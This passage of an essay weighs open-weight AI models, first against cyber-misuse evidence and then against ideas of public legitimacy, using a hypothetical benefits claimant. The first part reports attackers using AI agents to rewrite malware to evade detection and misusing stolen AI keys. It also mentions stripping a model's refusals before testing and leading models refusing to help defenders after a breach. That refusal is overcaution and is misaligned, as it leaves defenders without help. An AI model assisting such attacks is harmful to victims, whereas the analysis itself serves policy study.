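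This is fairly strong evidence that the release added to what attackers could do. For an ordinary criminal, the right comparison is with the tools they already had. Those did not include Mythos Preview, and the earlier open models failed the hardest tasks that GLM-5.3 sometimes solved. Hardware is still an obstacle, since GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and, according to KIberblick, needs at least 217 gigabytes to run. But a gang can rent suitable machines, and the cheap experiment used the smaller version.

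### Misuse that people have observed

None of these tests measured harm to real victims. A model that can build an exploit in a laboratory may still fail against a company with active defenders, and attackers may not know how to use it well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a ransomware analyst's warning, when GLM-5.2 came out in June, that criminals could now run their own tools for phishing and fraud without buying them from other criminals. Another researcher said in the same article that many AI-made exploits found in real use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

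The best-documented cases of harmful use involve closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic linked one hacking campaign to Russian espionage. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. They used AI agents to rewrite their malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

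In another group of cases, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. They also stole other companies' access keys for AI services and used one of those keys for about three weeks to carry out further attacks. Checking customers' identities gives a provider little protection when a criminal is using an honest customer's key.

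So closed access did not prevent serious misuse, and the models involved were not Anthropic's most capable. Apart from one case of distillation, the company found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Anthropic eventually detected the operations it describes and cut them off. If the same people had been running GLM-5.3 on their own machines, no provider could have detected them or cut them off, although the police and the victims' security staff could still have found them.

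Uneven detection also makes the public record misleading. Anthropic can describe misuse of Claude because it can see what its customers do, but nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded models. Suppose investigators discover half of all misuse on closed services and a twentieth of the misuse of open models. Ten known closed cases and one known open case would then imply 20 actual cases of each. The real detection rates are unknown, so the small number of documented open-model cases does not show whether such cases are rare or common.

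Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This does not establish that the attack depended on open weights, because an open-source agent program can run on a closed model, as with ChaosGPT. Anthropic notes that anyone can download agent programs that automate much of an attack. Restricting model weights would leave those programs available.

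### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reversed the roles people usually expect. The breach involved OpenAI's models, according to Axios. The defenders investigated it with the open-weight GLM-5.2 after leading American models refused to help.

Their experience supports the claim that defenders can need open models, and that refusals meant to stop attackers can obstruct defenders. It does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Closed models also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let them use through Project Glasswing. But defenders have to arrange such access before an attack, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.2 on the day.

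The incident also provides little evidence about the marginal risk of publishing weights, because the attacking models were closed. A rule that applied only to open releases would not have covered them.

### Testing a model that others can change

The obvious objection to Amodei's proposal is that a test before release covers only the developer's version, and other people can alter an open model afterwards. They could remove its refusals or fine-tune it to do things it failed to do in the test.

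Testers can deal with the first problem by weakening an open model's refusals before measuring what it can do, since attackers can do the same. CAISI did not go this far with GLM-5.2, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For a closed model, testers should examine the whole service, including its filters and how well they withstand attack. The same limit on acceptable risk would then often be harder for an open model to meet. For example, a closed model that could build exploits might pass because its filters were good, while an open model with identical weights might fail. Amodei's tests would apply to both kinds of model, but testers would have to account for how each model was released.

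New abilities are harder to anticipate. Testers could fine-tune a model on attack tasks before its release to see how much it improves, but they may have less time and money than the people who modify it later. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% about two months later. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's resources, and the company may have changed more than the cyber training. Even so, a regulator would be taking a considerable risk by approving a model because it fell just short of a dangerous level.

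Regulators could leave a safety margin and repeat the tests as methods improve. If a closed model failed a later test, the provider could restrict or withdraw it. With an open model, the developer could only warn people and stop distributing its own copies. Amodei mentions research into training methods that might make open-weight models safer, including work by Anthropic and AE Studio, but he describes it only as promising.

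Z.ai's delay suggests a practical compromise: a developer could first offer a model through a controlled service and publish the weights only after outsiders have tested it. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the week between its launch and the report's publication, though they called the results preliminary and did not say whether Moonshot should go ahead. A mandatory version would need to specify which results should stop a release. Amodei does not say in his statement how capable a model would have to be before its developer had to keep the weights private.

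## How much openness should count in judging legitimacy

An official can take a model that has passed every test Amodei proposes and use it on people without any right to do so. Tests before release measure what a model can do, and accuracy tests measure how often it gets the right answer, but neither measures legitimacy, the right to exercise power. Suppose a benefits office decides 99 claims in 100 correctly but never tells anyone how it decides. The people it treated correctly cannot know that it did, and the hundredth person cannot find out what went wrong. A tribunal that hears both sides and applies the law can still reach the wrong answer, but that mistake does not make its power illegitimate.

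### Why people must be able to check power

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that legitimate power must be open to checking. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) distinguishes what people use power for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. Good ends satisfy only the first of these. Power holders must also follow known rules, stay within limits and be open to challenge, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. And they need proper authority, which in a democracy comes from the people they govern.

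His argument runs as follows:

1. Power is one-way control. If an office can shape Joan's prospects and she cannot shape the office's, it has power over her.
2. Such power threatens her freedom from wrongful interference, her equality with the people who run the office, and the community's ability to govern itself.
3. Rules and democratic authorisation can reduce these threats, because they give the community some control over the office in return.
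4. People cannot enforce rules, or withdraw their authorisation, if they have no way of finding out what the office is doing.
5. So power of this kind is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that the office is using it rightfully.

Lazar calls this last condition the publicity requirement. He thinks publicity is part of what makes authority real, as well as a way of keeping officials honest. In his example, a town picks 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed. You could not tell this constable from an impostor, so even if the appointment did confer authority, that authority could hardly give you a reason to obey.

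The office owes its explanations to the whole community. Lazar thinks it owes them to the community first, because everyone has a stake in how public bodies use power. It doesn't have to explain every decision unprompted, but it must be able to explain its decisions, or its system for making them, when asked.

### Why the explanation need not be technical

Lazar says that publicity requires people to know which rules the office applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom to decide. He does not demand open weights or a detailed account of how a complex model works.

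His example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It spread each person's earnings evenly over a period, a method called income averaging, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. A later class action revealed that the scheme had no legal basis for using this rule. The crucial explanation fits in a sentence, and people could object to the scheme without understanding the software.

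Robodebt is an easy case, however, because it applied a simple formula. A language model that reads a claimant's file may not use a formula that anyone could write down. Lazar partly allows for this. He wants developers, where possible, to build models that let people see how much each factor contributed to a result, and he thinks a community governs itself less if it relies on systems that even scientists cannot understand. He claims only that officials can satisfy the publicity requirement without a full technical account.

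Some people would give up explanations in exchange for accuracy. Most patients, for example, would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. Governments that use AI often lack these advantages. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released. Decisions on benefit claims are easier to check, since experienced staff could decide a sample again and count the model's errors. But an office under pressure to save money may not share its claimants' interests, and Joan could not learn from a low error rate why the office rejected her claim.

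Another objection is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Lazar replies that institutions don't need to know what goes on in anyone's mind. An official can state the procedure she followed, the evidence she had and the reasons she gave, and an office that uses a model can do the same.

Lazar considers open weights useful mainly for testing. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can change one detail of a case and see whether the model's answer changes. He warns that such tests can mislead, because a person's race, for example, may be so bound up with the rest of their life that changing one field in a form proves little. People cannot learn from an open licence which rules an office applied or who authorised it to apply them.

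Lazar's concern with authority also applies to the model's developer. Building a model involves many small value judgements, and a public body that uses the model acts on those judgements in the public's name. For example, DeepSeek's training may have made V4 Pro more or less likely to treat incomplete paperwork as suspicious. No voter authorised DeepSeek to decide how such paperwork should be treated, and releasing the weights does not give it that authority.

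### Reasons, authors and answers

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri treats the lack of authorisation as a separate problem from secrecy. He says AI has an "opacity deficit", because people cannot follow its reasoning, and a "political community deficit", because it has no roots in a community whose shared judgements could give it authority. He applies both ideas to Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a published list of principles that it calls a constitution. Anyone can read and criticise the principles, which makes the system as a whole less opaque. But particular answers remain hard to explain, and a private company chose the principles for everyone else.

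Abiri's remedy is to have the public write the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, supervised by a legislature or another public body. The law would require developers of the most advanced models to train on it, or give them strong incentives to do so. Public "AI courts" would develop worked examples of how its principles apply, and developers would train on those too. He presents this as a thought experiment that assumes AI will transform power relationships and that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim.

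An open licence would let a city download V4 Pro and fine-tune it on principles its residents had voted for, without asking DeepSeek. But anyone who downloaded the city's version could train those principles out, also without asking. A law that applied only to developers would miss these altered copies, so it would also have to cover whoever deploys a model. The licence would make the residents' decision easier to carry out by letting anyone change the model, but the authority of the city's version would come from their vote.

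In a later paper, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks whether people subject to power see it as reasoned, authored and answerable. They see it as reasoned if they receive reasons they can understand, and as authored if the rules come from an institution they recognise as speaking for them. They see it as answerable if they can get a credible second look at a decision, and a remedy if it was wrong.

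| What people look for | What an open model supplies | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Removes some deliberate secrecy about the model | An explanation that an ordinary person can follow |
| Authorship | Lets a community adapt the model to its own rules | A public decision on what those rules should be |
| Answerability | Lets outsiders test the model and publish faults | A duty to reconsider a decision or put it right |

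Social media companies show why Abiri separates legitimacy from performance. They let far more people publish and organise, yet the public came to doubt that a few firms should decide who gets heard. Meta responded by setting up an Oversight Board, which reviews some decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but do not justify Meta's power to make them. Similarly, publishing a model's weights does not justify the developer's power over how the model is built.

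Abiri's definition of legitimacy as widespread belief has a weakness, because people can believe that power is rightful when it isn't. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents in China rated policies as more legitimate if the government had followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and the forms guaranteed no rights. Abiri credits the definition to the political theorist David Beetham. But in a passage that Abiri quotes in the earlier paper, Beetham says that power is legitimate if people's beliefs can justify it, and that merely believing it is legitimate is not enough.

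Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation displays the forms of accountability without the substance. A benefits office could do this by announcing on its website that it uses open-source AI. Claimants might trust the office more, although the announcement would give them no reasons for its decisions and no way to appeal them. Surveys of public trust can show whether people are likely to cooperate with an office, but a better guide to whether they should is Lazar's test of whether they could find out that the office was abusing its power.

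### A rejected claim

Suppose Joan applies for housing support. The office runs V4 Pro on its own machines, gives it her application and bank statements, and asks it to recommend a decision. The model recommends rejection. A staff member approves this within seconds, and Joan receives a letter saying that her income is too high. Her brother has been repaying her a loan in monthly instalments, which do not count as income under the benefits law in this example. But the office's system prompt tells the model to count every regular payment from a private person as income.

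*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, offers a way to work out what the licence does for her. It rejects the division of AI systems into open and closed, and describes eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application people use, and the human labour behind the system.

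Joan needs to see both the law and the instruction that the office gave the model, because the conflict between them is her best argument. The law is public, but she cannot learn the instruction from V4 Pro's weights, because somebody wrote it after downloading them.

The instruction appears in the system prompt, which the MIT licence does not require the office to show to anyone. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude, even though the model is closed. There may be good reasons to keep some instructions private. Nobel and colleagues note that the makers of Signal, a messaging app with open code, keep their spam detection private because spammers would adapt to it. The office might fairly keep its checks for forged documents confidential and show them only to a tribunal, but it has no such reason to hide how it defines income.

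Joan needs a record of which documents the model received, which version of the model and prompt the office used, what the model answered, and whether the member of staff changed anything. The office should give this record to Joan, her adviser and the tribunal, but should not publish it, because it includes her bank statements. An open licence would be unsuitable here because it gives everybody the same access.

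**A responsible person.** Somebody wrote the instruction about private payments, somebody approved it, and somebody signed off Joan's rejection without reading her file. Lazar thinks an adequate explanation must identify what each contributed. None of the eight components covers this. Nobel and colleagues include human labour, but they mean the work of the people who build AI, such as engineers and the low-paid workers who rate a model's answers. The MIT licence does not help Joan hold DeepSeek responsible either, since it disclaims all warranties.

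Joan needs to be able to appeal to an impartial person who can reverse the decision. Abiri adds that a remedy should correct the rule as well as the outcome. If the tribunal pays Joan but doesn't change the prompt, the office will reject the next person whose relatives repay a loan.

| What Joan needs | Closest component | Does the licence provide it? | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | System prompt | No | The office |
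| The system prompt | System prompt | No | The office |
| The record of the decision | Operational records | No | The office |
| A named responsible person | None | No | The office |
| An appeal | None | No | The legislature and a tribunal |

The licence provides none of the five. If the office also published its own software and prompts, Joan would have the first two, but she would still need a law or an official to give her the rest.

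Open weights can help her once she has the prompt and the record. An expert could run her case 100 times as the office did, then 100 times without the instruction about private payments. If the model recommended rejection 95 times with the instruction and five times without it, the tribunal would have strong evidence that the instruction caused the result. If it recommended rejection about as often both ways, the expert would look for a fault in the model or in how it read her documents. The tribunal could order this test without DeepSeek's permission, using the same version the office used.

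The test would cost money, and Joan might win without it by pointing to the sentence in the prompt that contradicts the law. The test would matter more if the prompt looked harmless and the model had still treated her unfairly.

### The critics of openness

Joan's problem is with the office, but other critics are more concerned about the companies that supply the technology. In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI. They accept that the most open systems allow some outside scrutiny and let people build on existing models. But a few large companies still control the resources needed to develop and run AI on a large scale, and talk of openness can distract from this.

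Nobel and colleagues draw on that paper to warn that openness can create a facade of democratic control. Even if a company gives away its weights, most people will use the model through cloud servers and applications owned by a handful of firms. Those firms can decide what political speech or research to allow. A startup that cannot afford its own servers may have to rent them from a company that sells a rival model.

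The criticism is right that an open licence cannot make this power legitimate. Openness still affects power, because an office that runs V4 Pro on its own machines depends on fewer companies than one that rents a closed model.

Nobel and colleagues identify a drawback that the *Nature* paper's argument about big companies does not cover. When individual users gain control of their own copies, society as a whole loses some control over what people do with them. This matters less in Joan's case, because she knows which office rejected her.

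Paris and Rismani (2025) make a broader criticism in *When Openness Fails*, arguing that people should judge openness by whether it achieves its purpose. They distinguish a release's properties, such as its licence, from the actions the release makes possible and from its intended effects. A licence may permit changes that hardly anyone can afford the computing power to make, and even people who can change a model may not gain the independence its developer hoped to give them.

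One invented example is a language model for a minority community's dialect. An organisation publishes its weights, code and training data so that local teachers and developers can adapt it. The release would meet most definitions of openness, but it could still fail if the community could not pay for the computing power, if all the instructions were in another language, or if nobody knew that "open source" meant they could change the model. The community might also adapt the model at first and later lose the staff to maintain it.

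The approach borrows from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its people and institutions. It explains why the same licence can succeed or fail at the benefits office, depending on the purpose it is judged against. The release works well to free the office from dependence on DeepSeek, at least while the office can maintain the model, but it does almost nothing to make the office accountable to claimants.

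However, Paris and Rismani offer no measurements, and their standard could be unfair to developers. An organisation cannot abolish poverty or discrimination by publishing everything it has, so it seems harsh to call its openness a failure because they persist. Somebody also has to decide which purpose counts. Stallman would say it is users' freedom, which a release achieves even if few people ever change the program. The criticism is most useful against a developer who promises a particular benefit, such as autonomy for a community, and offers the licence as proof of delivering it.

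### The power to leave, copy and modify

Defenders of openness reply to these criticisms, with good reason, that the ability to leave a system, copy it and change the copy is itself a check on power. It works even if hardly anyone uses it, because a developer who knows that users could leave has a reason to treat them well. Nobel and colleagues give this view some support by arguing that open models let teams in cities such as Nairobi and São Paulo adapt advanced AI to local needs that central providers have neglected.

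Lazar's definition of power as one-way control strengthens the reply, because someone who can keep a working copy of a model is under less of that control. DeepSeek has little power over an office that runs V4 Pro on its own machines. It therefore has less to justify to that office than a company would if it could change or withdraw the office's model at any time. On this view, openness contributes to legitimacy by reducing the power that needs to be legitimate.

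Whether the reply holds depends on who can leave. The office can leave DeepSeek, but Joan has to deal with the office because no other body will pay her housing support. She could download V4 Pro, delete the instruction about private payments and obtain a recommendation in her favour, but the office could ignore it because it would still have the budget and the legal power to decide.

An open model might still help Joan indirectly. A charity that advises claimants could run V4 Pro and learn what sort of evidence the model tends to overlook. The charity would not need the office's records, which the tribunal's test requires, but without the office's prompt it could only estimate how the model would treat a real claim. This would give claimants a little more influence but would not entitle them to an answer.

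### How the EU AI Act weighs openness

The EU AI Act's exemption for openly licensed systems does not cover high-risk uses. It also excludes practices that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines.

Developers of general-purpose models, which other people can adapt to many tasks, qualify for the narrower relief from technical documentation only if their licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

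This relief ends if a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

Nobel and colleagues complain that the Act favours models with open weights under vaguely defined licences, without making developers disclose their training data or fine-tuning methods. The Act does require a summary of training content, but this only partly addresses the complaint, because the summary would not show how a developer taught the model to treat particular requests. Excusing open developers from writing documentation is also somewhat odd, because weights are hard to interpret and outsiders who download them need good documentation more than most people do.

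The Act's treatment of high-risk uses is more convincing. The Act classes assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the office could not avoid its duties by pointing to V4 Pro's licence. Once the high-risk rules apply, a person in Joan's position can ask for a clear explanation of the model's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, if it significantly affects her. She would have the same right if the office had used a closed model.

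### Three ways to weigh openness

People who treat openness as decisive may mean that it is sufficient for legitimacy or that it is necessary. Two invented towns make both claims easier to judge. The office in Northtown runs V4 Pro, an open model, but keeps its prompt secret and allows no appeal. The office in Southtown rents a closed model, but it publishes its rules and prompt, keeps records, names a responsible official and lets claimants appeal. If openness were sufficient, Northtown's decisions would be legitimate even though nobody there could discover an abuse. Joan's case is a good reason to reject that conclusion.

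The claim that openness is necessary is more serious. Stallman thinks a public agency must control its own computing, and Southtown does not control its own. Its provider could change the model overnight, after which the office might treat two identical claims differently without knowing why. But Southtown could reduce this risk with a contract that fixes the model version and keeps it available for appeals. It could also have staff decide every disputed claim afresh. If it did both, it would be hard to argue that its decisions were less legitimate than Northtown's.

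Openness could instead be one factor among several, alongside clear rules, reasons, authorisation and appeals. This fits the relationship between a developer and the people who hold copies of its model, because control over their own tools has some value to them even when the developer behaves well. It works less well for people like Joan if strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. An office should not be able to make up for the lack of an appeal with a generous licence. The AI Act largely avoids this mistake because it stops giving credit for openness in high-risk uses.

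On the remaining view, held by Nobel and colleagues, openness is neither good nor bad in itself. Its value depends on which components are open, how far, and for what purpose. This explains why Joan gains more from the prompt than from the weights, why her records should stay private, and why the same kind of release can be welcome for a spelling checker but alarming for a model that builds cyberattacks.

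The instrumental view is dangerous because officials may use it to avoid public scrutiny altogether. If only results matter, they could appoint a trusted inspector, let nobody else see anything, and claim that the inspector does the job as well as the public would. Lazar gives a reason to refuse: people who govern themselves must be able to find out whether others are using power over them rightfully. An inspector's private assurance does not let them do that.

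But Lazar treats publicity as essential, and an open licence is only one possible means to it. The most defensible position is therefore to require publicity from anyone who governs people with AI, and to value an open licence by how much it contributes to that publicity. It can contribute a lot where a developer has power over its users, but it usually contributes little where an office has power over claimants, and then only if the office first discloses its rules and keeps proper records.

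Openness is still worth having. If Northtown adopted all of Southtown's procedures and kept its open model, Joan would have some reason to prefer Northtown, because her tribunal could rerun the decision on the same weights years later, even if the company that made the model refused to help or had gone out of business.
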